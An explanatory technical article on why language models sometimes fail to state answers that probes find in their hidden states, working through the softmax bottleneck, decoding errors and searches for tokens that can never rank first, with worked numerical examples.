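# Does the output layer keep language models from stating answers they represent?

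## How a hidden state becomes a written answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, a separate rule picks one piece, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. These models answer many factual questions correctly but also get many wrong. Facts missing from a model's parameters don't seem to explain every error. On some of the questions a model gets wrong, researchers can pick out the right answer from the numbers inside the network, so the model seems to lose some answers before it writes them.

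When a language model fails to state an answer it represents, one possible cause is the last few operations, which turn its final vector into words. These operations are simple enough to follow by hand.

### From the question to the final hidden state

A model reads and writes tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual vocabulary as containing common word segments, frequent whole words, and all single characters, so that any word can be spelled out. "New York City" might take three tokens and "NYC" one. In a chat system, a template first joins the question to any standing instructions and worked examples, and the resulting prompt ends where the reply should begin.

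The network, a transformer in nearly all current models, gives each token a vector of D numbers, where D is usually in the thousands, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), so the vector at the top of the stack is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the blocks at that position.

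A hidden state is the vector at one position in one layer. A model with 32 layers that reads a prompt of 50 tokens computes 1,600 hidden states. Only the state at the last position of the prompt, after the last layer, is used directly to predict the first token of the answer.

That vector then goes through a final normalization. In layer normalization, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's D numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Many current models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. Ferrando and colleagues note that the scaling step puts every vector on a sphere of radius √D. Making the vector longer therefore doesn't change any token's score, and only a change of direction can. The normalized vector is the final hidden state, written h below.

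### The output layer, with invented numbers

Between h and a set of probabilities stands the output layer, also called the LM head. It consists of the unembedding matrix, which has V rows and D columns, and a function called softmax. Each row of the matrix is the unembedding vector of one token. The dot product of that row with h (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add) gives the token's logit, its raw score:

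z(v) = w(v) · h

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the vocabulary:

p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and a token is always 1.22 times as probable as one whose logit is 0.2 lower.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Where is the Empire State Building located?" as an illustration. Suppose that a small, weak model has D = 3 and computes h = (2, 1, 1) for this question. Four tokens could start the answer, and all others score so low that their probabilities round to zero.

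| First token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | (2.0, 0.5, 0.5) | 5.0 | 0.44 |
| New | (1.5, 1.0, 0.8) | 4.8 | 0.36 |
| NYC | (1.0, 1.2, 0.7) | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| Boston | (1.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 2.8 | 0.05 |

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) defines the selection margin as the logit of the right answer's first token minus the logit of its strongest competitor. For "New" the margin is 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2, so "Chicago" ranks narrowly above it.

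The output layer produces a list of probabilities, and a separate decoding step chooses a token from it. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Here it chooses "Chicago" and appends it to the prompt. The network then runs again on the longer text, producing a new final hidden state and a new list. If a marker that ends the text now has probability 0.60 and a comma, which would lead to "Chicago, Illinois", has 0.40, greedy decoding chooses the end marker and the reader sees only the wrong answer "Chicago".

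What if the answer had started with "New"? Let the model then give "York" 0.98, "City" 0.90 and the end marker 0.95. The probability of a complete answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

For "New York City" that comes to 0.36 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.30, and for "Chicago" 0.44 × 0.60, or about 0.26. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one it has just written. Greedy decoding misses this because it doesn't compute the probabilities of the tokens that would follow the first token of "New York City".

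Each additional token lowers the product of the token probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Researchers therefore often also report a length-normalized score, the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens. With the end marker counted as a token, "New York City" scores 0.74 and "Chicago" 0.51.

Beam search keeps the few most probable partial texts at every step and returns the best complete one. If it kept two, it would have "Chicago" and "New" after the first step. After the second, "New York" would be ahead of the finished "Chicago", with a probability of 0.35 against 0.26, and the search would go on to return "New York City". Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting sharpens or flattens them and a cutoff removes the unlikely tokens. Sampling with a cutoff is called truncated sampling. With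 the probabilities in the table, plain sampling starts with "Chicago" 44% of the time.

### The puzzle, and where an answer can go missing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*. Gekhman and colleagues use a linear probe. They give the model a question and a candidate answer, and the probe estimates from the hidden state how likely the candidate is to be correct. The probe can identify an answer that the model does not write. For example, it might give "New York City" 0.9 and "Chicago" 0.2 even though the model writes "Chicago". This happens often enough that Gekhman and colleagues report an average relative gap of 40 percent between internal and output-based scores.

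Success with this kind of probe does not show that h contained the answer and the output layer dropped it. The probe reads a state computed after the candidate answer has entered the prompt, whereas the output layer has to start the answer without being given a candidate, and producing a name is a different task from recognizing it. Other probes do read the last position of the bare prompt, from which the model produces its next token, but often at an earlier layer, as in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a 2026 paper on yes/no questions. A probe also has its own weights, fitted to the property the researcher chose, so it can pick up a pattern that the rest of the network does not use. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, distinguish the availability of information in a representation from its causal use.

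There are five places to look for the missing answer.

- Before the final hidden state. A middle layer may hold usable evidence for New York which later layers drown out or cancel, since they can add a vector that points the other way. The output layer then works correctly on a state that favors Chicago.
- In the output layer. V is much larger than D in a real model, so there are combinations of logits that no h can produce, and the right answer might need one of them.
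- At the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper that is also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe short answers as a two-step affair: the first token selects an answer, and the later tokens complete it under tight constraint from what precedes them. After "Chicago" there is no easy way back to New York.
- In the decoding rule, as when greedy decoding passed over the more probable "New York City".
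- In tokenization. The tokenizer makes "New York City" begin with "New", a token it shares with New Orleans and New Delhi. It also makes "New" and "NYC" compete for probability although both lead to the same city.

These overlap. The first token is a point in the text, while the others are parts of the system that generates it. A wrong first token can come from a poor final hidden state, from the decoding rule, or from two spellings of the answer that divide its probability. A correct first token also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a correct "New" can still continue as an incorrect "New Jersey". Ruscio and Thompson therefore treat getting the first token right and getting the answer right as separate events.

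### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model has the answer but cannot say it" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One reading is that the output layer cannot express the answer. Suppose the table instead placed the unembedding vector of "New" exactly halfway between those of "Chicago" and "NYC", at (1.5, 0.85, 0.6). Its logit would then be the average of theirs for every h, so it could never exceed both, and "New" could not rank first after any prompt. Greedy decoding could never start an answer with that token, even if the earlier layers had better knowledge. This reading concerns only the weights of the unembedding matrix, so a researcher can check it without running the model.

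A much weaker claim is that the output layer can express the answer, but the final hidden state gives it too little support. The layer in the original table can express the answer, since at h = (1, 2, 1) the logits would be 4.3 for "New", 4.1 for "NYC" and 3.5 for "Chicago". Suppose instead that the question produces h = (3, 0.5, 0.5). "Chicago" now has probability 0.68 and "New" 0.23. With the same continuations as before, the complete answer "Chicago" has probability 0.41 and "New York City" 0.19. A more thorough search would only return "Chicago" more reliably. Fixing this error requires changing either the hidden state or the output layer's rows. A logit depends on both, so a low logit does not by itself show which one is at fault.

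Another claim is that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the answer the decoding rule produces. This happened at h = (2, 1, 1), where the right string had probability 0.30 and the string that greedy decoding wrote had 0.26. A wider search is enough to fix this, without changing the network.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, make a similar distinction for machine translation. A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the output the model scores highest, and a model error occurs when the score itself favors a bad output. The output missed in a search error may be worse than the one the decoder found. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021), which studies models that solve integration problems, defines both errors in terms of correctness. A search error occurs when a correct solution has much higher probability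 than the returned one but the search does not return it, and a model error occurs when the returned solution has much higher probability than the correct one. These definitions fit the puzzle better, and comparing the probabilities of the two answers shows which error occurred. But "model error" covers both an output layer that is incapable of stating the correct answer and a hidden state that does not support it. Distinguishing between these requires examining the weights.

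The comparison also depends on what counts as one answer. With h = (2, 1, 1) again, if the end marker follows "Chicago" with probability 0.95 instead of 0.60, the string "Chicago" has probability 0.42 and "New York City" has 0.30, so a perfect search for the most probable string returns the wrong city. Yet the answers that begin with "New York", together with "NYC", still have a total probability of about 0.50, against 0.44 for everything that begins with "Chicago". Judged string by string, this is a model error. But when the probabilities of all the surface forms of an answer (the different strings that express it) are added together, the model gives New York the higher probability, and a rule that pooled them would have written it.

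## What theorems say a low-rank output layer can and cannot express

The output layer turns D numbers into V logits, where V is usually in the tens or hundreds of thousands. Much of what such a map can and cannot produce follows from linear algebra alone, whatever the earlier layers compute.

### The rank limit

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, looked at many contexts at once, where a context is the text before the next token. Take N contexts and stack their final hidden states as the rows of a matrix H, with N rows and D columns. With W for the unembedding matrix, all the logits fit into one table:

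L = H Wᵀ

L has N rows and V columns. Every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows of Wᵀ, so the rank of L, its number of linearly independent rows, is at most D.

Softmax gives log p(v) = z(v) − log Σ exp z(u), which subtracts the same number from every entry in a given row of L. Each new row is a combination of the old row and a row of ones, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most D + 1. If the true log-probabilities of the N contexts form a matrix of rank higher than D + 1, no network with this output layer can reproduce all of them. Yang and colleagues called this the softmax bottleneck.

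For example, suppose D = 1 and there are three tokens, so the hidden state h and each unembedding vector w(i) are single numbers. The log of p(1)/p(2) is then h(w(1) − w(2)), and the log of p(1)/p(3) is h(w(1) − w(3)). If the correct probabilities in one context are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the two ratios are equal, so w(2) must equal w(3). If the correct probabilities in a second context are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the ratios differ, so w(2) and w(3) must differ too. An output layer can therefore produce the correct probabilities in either context, but not in both.

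The log-probabilities in this example have rank 2, which equals D + 1, but the output layer still cannot produce them. A rank of at most D + 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Yang and colleagues show that a network that can compute any h for any context can produce the true log-probabilities if and only if D is at least the smallest rank obtainable by adding a constant to each row of them. Subtracting each row's mean produces that smallest rank. In this example it is 2 and D is 1, so the condition fails.

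Nobody knows whether real language exceeds the limit, because computing its rank would require the true next-token probabilities of English. Yang and colleagues therefore offer high rank as a hypothesis. They point out that "north" often precedes "Korea" in a news article on international politics but rarely does in a textbook on American domestic history. They also doubt that averaging a few hundred basic meanings could produce all the others. These are only intuitions, though reasonable ones. They were able to measure the rank of models. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for which they used a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary softmax model with D = 400 produced log-probabilities of rank 400. A variant that averages several softmax distributions reached 9,981. Training experiments are needed to determine whether the extra rank makes a better model.

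Rank is also a poor guide to the size of the error. Adding a little random noise to a low-rank matrix gives it full rank, but a low-rank layer could still match every entry to several decimal places. A model whose output layer has too low a rank to reproduce the target probabilities exactly can therefore still come very close to them.

The derivation covers only one next-token prediction. The probability of "New York City" is a product of token probabilities, each computed from a different final hidden state, and the rank bound for one step does not directly limit that product. But *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that logits over longer token sequences are also low-dimensional.

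### Why the limit does not erase information

It is tempting to picture the bottleneck as a narrow pipe through which only part of the model's knowledge gets out. That picture is wrong for the output layer, because the layer maps a small space into a larger one. Suppose W has rank D, so that its D columns are linearly independent. If two final hidden states h and h′ gave the same logits, then W(h − h′) would be zero, and independence would force h = h′. Different states always give different logits, and a fixed formula recovers the state:

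h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ z

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so softmax can hide at most one direction. Two states give the same probabilities only if W(h − h′) has the same value in every coordinate. For two different states, that requires a vector u with w(v) · u = 1 for every token v, which means that the tips of all V unembedding vectors lie on one flat surface that doesn't pass through the origin. The probabilities determine h completely if no such u exists, and otherwise determine everything except its position along u. Even then, the final normalization leaves at most two candidates for h, because it puts h on a sphere (or an ellipsoid, after the learned scale factors), which a line crosses at most twice.

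The invented model that answered "Chicago" shows how the recovery goes. The differences between its logits can be read from its exact probabilities. "Chicago" is 0.2 above "New", 1.1 above "NYC" and 2.2 above "Boston". With the unembedding vectors from the table, this gives three equations:

0.5 h₁ − 0.5 h₂ − 0.3 h₃ = 0.2

1.0 h₁ − 0.7 h₂ − 0.2 h₃ = 1.1

0.8 h₁ + 0.2 h₂ + 0.4 h₃ = 2.2

Their only solution is h = (2, 1, 1), the state the example started from. In a real model, the exact probabilities of D + 1 suitably chosen tokens would be enough to recover the hidden state.

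A linear probe on the final hidden state h computes a weighted sum a · h. Since h is a linear function of the logits, this score is also a weighted sum of the logits. So if a linear probe can pick out New York from h, a linear probe on the V logits can produce exactly the same scores, and the output layer cannot have destroyed that information. This assumes exact arithmetic. If changing h in some direction barely changes the logits, rounding may erase the information in that direction.

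Most of the information is lost one step later, when the decoding rule replaces the whole list with one token. A choice among 49,152 tokens, the vocabulary size of one tokenizer in current research use, conveys at most 15.6 bits, while the final hidden state holds thousands of numbers. So the question about the output layer is whether it can rank the right token high enough.

### Tokens that can never rank first

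A low-rank output layer can make some tokens unargmaxable, meaning that no final hidden state gives them the highest score. This happens because of where a token's unembedding vector lies relative to the others. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, credit Demeter and colleagues (2020) with identifying this weakness in language models.

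The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Suppose that token t has its vector inside the convex hull of the rest:

w(t) = Σ a(i) w(i), with all a(i) ≥ 0 and Σ a(i) = 1

Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives z(t) = Σ a(i) z(i). For every h, the logit of t is a weighted average of other logits, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The same is true of "New" in the example where it lies halfway between "Chicago" and "NYC".

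The converse also holds. If w(t) lies outside the hull of the others, a flat surface separates it from them. An h perpendicular to that surface and pointing toward w(t) gives t a strictly higher logit than every other token.

Here is an example with D = 2 and four tokens:

- w1 = (1, 0)
- w2 = (−1/2, √3/2)
- w3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)
- w4 = (0.1, 0)

The first three form a triangle around the origin, and w4 lies inside it, since w4 = 0.4 w1 + 0.3 w2 + 0.3 w3. Token 4 therefore never ranks first. Its probability also has a ceiling. Write S for exp z1 + exp z2 + exp z3. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

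exp z4 ≤ 0.4 exp z1 + 0.3 exp z2 + 0.3 exp z3 ≤ 0.4 S

The probability of token 4 is exp z4 / (S + exp z4), which is then at most 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The true maximum is 0.252, near h = (0.19, 0), where token 1 has probability 0.30.

Unargmaxable tokens can still appear in text. At h = (1, 0), token 1 has probability 0.54, token 4 has 0.22 and the other two have 0.12 each, so plain sampling would produce token 4 about one time in five. Beam search can also produce it, but greedy decoding never will. Whatever the decoding rule, the model cannot give token 4 a high probability. At h = (5, 0), token 1's probability rises to almost 0.99 and token 4's falls to about 0.01.

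Some output layers add a learned constant, a bias b(v), to each logit, and this changes the condition. As Grivas and colleagues set it out, token t ranks first at h if

(w(i) − w(t)) · h + b(i) − b(t) < 0 for every other token i.

Each inequality restricts h to one side of a flat surface, and t is unargmaxable when no point satisfies all V − 1 of them. A bias can let a token inside the hull rank first. If token 4 has a bias of 1 and the others have none, it ranks first at h = (0, 0), with a logit of 1 against 0, 0 and 0. Without a bias, only the direction of h affects the order of the tokens, but with one, the length matters too. Token 4 ranks first only inside a triangle whose corners are all less than 2.3 from the origin, so a network whose final hidden states all had length 3 would never rank it first.

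### Only some rankings are possible

Grivas and colleagues also describe how a low-rank output layer limits whole rankings of tokens, as well as which token can come first. With D = 2, each pair of tokens has a line through the origin on which their logits tie, and crossing it swaps their order. Four tokens make six pairs, and six different lines cut the plane into 12 wedges. Every h inside a wedge gives the same ranking, and each wedge gives a different one. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, so half of those rankings cannot occur.

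In the example, token 4's logit is an average of the others, so it can be neither highest nor lowest. The output layer can therefore produce only the 12 of the 24 rankings that have token 4 in second or third place.

Moving the vectors changes which rankings are possible but, special alignments aside, not how many. If w4 moves to (−1, 0), outside the triangle, all four tokens can rank first, but there are still only 12 possible rankings. The proportion of rankings that are possible shrinks quickly as the vocabulary grows. With D = 2, V tokens have V(V − 1) possible rankings, so ten tokens have 90 out of 3,628,800. All rankings become possible once D reaches V − 1, which is why the invented city model, with four tokens and D = 3, could produce every ranking. In real models, D is far below V − 1. However, a decoder uses only the top of the ranking, and two rankings of 100,000 tokens differ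 mostly far below the top.

### One right token is always within reach, in theory

By contrast, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that when D is at least 2, for a vocabulary of any size, there is an output matrix that lets any token rank first with any probability a top token can have.

Their proof places the V unembedding vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1. No point on a circle is an average of other points on it, so no vector is inside the convex hull of the others. Token t ranks first when h = α w(t) for some positive number α. Its logit is then α, and every other token's logit is α times the cosine of the angle between its vector and w(t), which is less than 1. As α grows from near zero, the probability of t rises continuously from close to 1/V towards 1. The most likely of V tokens always has a probability of at least 1/V, so this covers every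 case. The same matrix works for all contexts, and only h has to change. If D is greater than 2, the extra coordinates can be set to zero.

Godey and Artzi conclude that, in theory, the bottleneck does not affect greedy decoding, and they look for its harm in training instead. The theorem shows that a good matrix exists, but not whether training finds one.

It also doesn't account for numerical precision. If V = 100,000 vectors are spaced evenly around the circle, neighbors are 2π/100,000 radians apart. The logit of token t then exceeds its neighbor's by α(1 − cos(2π/100,000)), or about 0.000000002 α. For t to be ten times as probable as its neighbor, this difference must be ln 10, or about 2.3, so α must be about 1.2 billion. Both logits are then about 1.2 billion too. 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 128 apart, so rounding would erase the difference of 2.3, and the two-dimensional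 construction would fail in practice.

With the thousands of dimensions that models now use, width is no serious obstacle to making a single token the most likely one. Random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even the closest of 100,000 others typically has a dot product of only about 0.07 with a given one. For such vectors, setting h = α w(t) with an α of about 14 gives token t 90 percent of the probability. The normalized state in a model of this width is longer than that, with length 64 before the learned factors rescale it.

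### Several likely tokens at once

Another weakness of the circle is that the second-ranked token is always a neighbor of the first. The model can therefore never rank two tokens on opposite sides as its top two, even though predicting language often requires this. How many tokens can a layer of realistic width rank at the top together?

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models. They require accurate probabilities only for the m most likely tokens. They prove bounds under which even a randomly initialized output matrix can produce these probabilities for rather large m, and they support the bounds with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify.

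The forum post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* outlines the main step. The entries of W are drawn from a normal distribution, and m tokens are picked at random. The vector h₁ is the combination of those tokens' own unembedding vectors that gives each of them a logit of exactly 1. With high probability, all the other tokens have logits below 1. Multiplying h₁ by a large number then gives nearly all the probability to the chosen tokens, about 1/m each. According to the post, the proof uses some simplifying assumptions.

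Giving the chosen tokens unequal probabilities requires a second vector, h₂. If m is at most D and the chosen unembedding vectors are linearly independent, some h₂ gives those tokens any desired logits, such as the logs of their target probabilities. The state c h₁ + h₂ then keeps the chosen tokens in the right proportions for every c, and raising c lowers the combined probability of the other tokens.

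If D = 4,096, V = 100,000 and the entries of W are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the logits that h₁ gives to the other tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of roughly √(m/(D − m)). The largest of 100,000 such logits seldom exceeds 4.8 standard deviations, so it usually stays below 1 until m reaches about 170. This is a rough estimate for random matrices, not Basri and Jacobs's bound. Still, a factual question rarely has more than a handful of plausible first tokens, which is far fewer than 170.

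No output matrix can rank every large set of tokens above all other tokens. Any D + 2 points in D dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point (Radon's theorem). At that point, a weighted average of one group's unembedding vectors equals a weighted average of the other's. The same weighted averages of their logits are therefore equal for every hidden state h, so neither group's tokens can all outrank the other's. The smaller group has at most D/2 + 1 members, so for any matrix with D = 4,096, some set of at most 2,049 tokens can never fill the top places.

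The existence of a good h also doesn't mean that a network computes it. The proof finds h₁ by inverting a matrix that depends on which tokens are wanted. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* calls it implausible that trained networks do this, and notes that Basri and Jacobs do not claim it. The post describes a method that needs less computation, which a tiny trained network seems to have learned. Each token is assigned a few coordinates of the state, as if at random. The network switches on all the coordinates assigned to the wanted tokens, and a token's logit reflects how many of its own coordinates are on. Wanted tokens always get the full score, and an unwanted token gets it only if the wanted tokens' coordinates happen to include all of its own, which was rare in the trained network. The post presents this as a toy example and says there is no evidence that large language models do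 the same.

*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) contrasts with these results. A mode here is a separate cluster of likely words. As Godey and Artzi summarize the argument, a single hidden state cannot be close to the unembedding vectors of all the possible next words at once.

A made-up case shows how this can happen with only four tokens. Two friends can't choose between Paris and Italy, toss a coin, and book a flight to one of them. "Paris" and "Italy" should have about half the probability each. Suppose that the unembedding vectors have picked up the relation between capitals and countries, so that w(Paris) − w(France) = w(Rome) − w(Italy). Rearranged, this becomes

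w(Paris) + w(Italy) = w(France) + w(Rome)

The logits of "Paris" and "Italy" then have the same sum as those of "France" and "Rome" for every h, so the products of the probabilities are also equal: p(Paris) × p(Italy) = p(France) × p(Rome). If "Paris" and "Italy" both have probability x, then "France" and "Rome" together have at least 2x, so x can't exceed 0.25. The model therefore gives the two destinations nobody proposed at least as much probability as the two that were proposed. Radon's theorem guarantees such a constraint only for some group of tokens, possibly a very large one, but here the regularity of the vocabulary produces one with two tokens on each side.

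This kind of coincidence can even put the wrong token first. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(v) over the true next tokens. For a fixed W, the best h is the one at which the gradient is zero, and that works out to

Σ p(v) w(v) = Σ p*(v) w(v)

where p* is the true distribution. The model gets the average unembedding vector right and may get everything else wrong. Now let D = 2, with Paris at (1, 1), Rome at (1, −1), France at (−1, 1) and Italy at (−1, −1). The first coordinate separates cities from countries and the second separates France from Italy. Suppose that some other prompt has the true probabilities in the second column below.

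| Token | True probability | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Italy | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Rome | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| France | 0 | 0.14 |

The true probability of a city is 0.65 and that of a French place is 0.40. The best fit matches both probabilities, but with these vectors it has to treat the two properties as independent. It therefore gives "Rome" a probability of 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 and ranks it first, although "Paris" is the most likely token. The layer can rank "Paris" first, for example at h = (1, 1). A proof that every token can rank first therefore does not rule out this error in a trained model, because the h that minimizes the loss may not be one that ranks the most likely token first.

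A simple probability cutoff can't repair such errors afterwards, because it would have to remove "Rome" before "Paris". *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows that W can be used to identify which tokens may have errors due to the bottleneck, regardless of their relative probability. In the example, every true distribution with the same average vector gives "Paris" at least 0.05 and "Rome" at least 0.25, while "France" and "Italy" could each be zero. A decoder that kept only tokens whose true probability must be above zero would correctly drop "France" but also wrongly drop "Italy", because the four probabilities don't contain enough information to tell the true distribution from the others.

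All of this depends on w(Paris) + w(Italy) being equal, or nearly equal, to w(France) + w(Rome). If the two sums differ by a vector e, the log of the ratio of P(Paris)P(Italy) to P(France)P(Rome) is e · h. For "Paris" and "Italy" each to be ten times as likely as either of the others, e · h has to be 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. If h has length 64 and points along e, e only needs a length of 0.07. If the four word vectors were random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, e would have a length of about 2.

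That partly reconciles the two papers. Basri and Jacobs's construction uses a random matrix and a random set of tokens, which makes near-equalities of this kind extremely unlikely. But tokens that compete after a real prompt tend to be related in meaning, and related tokens are the most likely to have vectors that line up. Still, Basri and Jacobs's experiments on trained matrices are evidence against the problem being common. It should be even rarer for short factual answers, because the layer usually has to raise only one first token above the rest, or two when, for example, the answer can start with either "New" or "NYC".

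## Searches of trained output layers for tokens that can never rank first

Anyone with a model's weights can look for tokens whose unembedding vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) found that a standard program for computing convex hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. For a word t to rank first, the hidden state h must have a negative dot product with w(i) − w(t) for every other word i. Each of these difference vectors rules out directions for h near its own, and the test labels t as interior if no direction is left. They compared the test with an exact calculation on the first ten dimensions of one model. Nearly all the words the test labeled interior were interior, and it found 68 percent of the interior words.

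Demeter and colleagues trained two kinds of small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. One was an AWD-LSTM with an ordinary softmax, and the other used Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes (MoS). MoS averages several softmax distributions, but an interior word still can't rank first, because its probability in each distribution is at most a weighted average of other words' probabilities, with the same weights each time. For comparison, they used a trigram model, which estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the previous two words and has no vectors, so no hull. They recorded the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged over the top 500 words in each group.

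| Model | D | Interior words (%) | Random words (%) | Trigram model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 0.004 | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 0.018 | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 0.113 | 43.3 | 12.5 |
| MoS | 50 | 0.4 | 22.9 | 16.8 |
| MoS | 100 | 8.6 | 50.5 | 22.6 |
| MoS | 200 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 30.9 |

The effect fades as D grows, but mainly in the mixture model. Ignoring biases, a truly interior word can't have a probability above 50 percent, because some other word is always at least as probable. An average of 40 percent is therefore close to that limit, and some of the words labeled interior at D = 200 may not have been interior. The test also can't show how common interior words are, because Demeter and colleagues tuned it separately for each model so that it would label at least 1,000 of them.

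The harm to the model as a whole was small. Mixing some trigram probability into the MoS model with D = 100, in contexts likely to precede an interior word, lowered perplexity from 646 to 307 on interior words in the test text, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better.

### An exact test

Grivas and colleagues developed a method that gives a definite answer for each token. For t to win, h must satisfy one inequality for each of the other V − 1 tokens. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, can determine whether any h satisfies them all. Their program looks for the largest ball that fits inside the region where t wins:

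maximize r, subject to (w(i) − w(t)) · h + r ‖w(i) − w(t)‖ ≤ b(t) − b(i) for every i ≠ t

The unknowns are the ball's center h and its radius r. If the largest possible r is above zero, t ranks first at the center. If no ball fits, t is unargmaxable. The program also keeps every coordinate of h between −100 and 100, because an unbounded region may have no largest ball and because real networks don't produce arbitrarily large numbers.

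The linear program was slow for vocabularies above about 1,000 tokens, so a quicker search runs first. It starts at h = w(t), since a vector tends to have a large dot product with itself. If another token i has the highest logit there, the search reflects h across the surface on which t and i tie, which puts t ahead of i by exactly as much as it was behind. The search then checks for a new leader and repeats. If t still isn't first after 2,500 steps, the linear program runs.

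In the invented city model, the search needs one reflection to show that "New" can rank first. It starts at h = (1.5, 1.0, 0.8), the unembedding vector of "New", where "Chicago" has a logit of 3.90 and "New" has 3.89. Reflecting h across the surface where the two logits are equal moves it to about (1.483, 1.017, 0.810), where "New" has 3.89 and "Chicago" has 3.88. "NYC" and "Boston" are well below both, so "New" ranks first there.

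A bias allows more rankings: with D = 2 and four tokens, Grivas and colleagues count 18 possible rankings out of 24, up from 12 without a bias. Some of the regions that give the extra rankings are bounded, so the limit of ±100 on hidden-state coordinates can affect whether a token is found to be unargmaxable. To check the limit, they ran 10 million sentence pairs through two of the translation models in which they had found unargmaxable tokens. Every coordinate of the final hidden state stayed within ±95.4.

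Some models adjust the logits in a way that can't change which token ranks first. Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, applies a soft cap, which replaces each logit z with c tanh(z/c) and so keeps it between −c and c. A bias adds a different number to each token's logit, but the cap applies the same increasing function to all of them, so the token with the highest logit still has the highest after capping. With c = 30, logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, and the first token goes from 148 times as probable as the second to about 20 times. This affects sampling but not greedy decoding, unless rounding makes two very large logits equal. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) proposes applying a learned increasing function to the logits. Such a function can raise the rank of the log-probability matrix, but it can't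 make an unargmaxable token rank first because it also preserves the order of the logits.

### What the searches found

Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models: GPT-2, which continues a text, and six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which fill in blanks. None had an unargmaxable token, and the quick search established this for every model in fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. They also tested 143 translation models, of which 13 had between 1 and 184 unargmaxable tokens each. All 13 came from one group of 32 models with D = 512 and a bias.

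Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were recognizable word stems, "erecti" and most of a Russian word for "preliminary". The tokenizer rarely produced either, and the models could spell the same words with other tokens. Grivas and colleagues didn't expect any effect on translation quality.

A small D alone doesn't explain these cases. With 10,000 tokens and random weights, they expected no unargmaxable tokens once D exceeded about 30. D was far larger in the 13 models, so training must have arranged their token vectors unfavorably, mostly for infrequent tokens.

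Later searches of language models have mostly given similar results. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more models and found no unargmaxable words. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) found none in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B or Llama-3.1-70B at full precision. These Llama models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a search of models released in 2025 or 2026.

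Qwen2.5, a multilingual family also from 2024, is the exception. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Pappalardo found 2,233 unargmaxable rows out of about 152,000, and 2,212 of them were exact duplicates of other rows. Tokens with identical rows always tie, so none of them can rank strictly first. When they tie for the top score, a decoder that breaks ties by token number always picks the same one.

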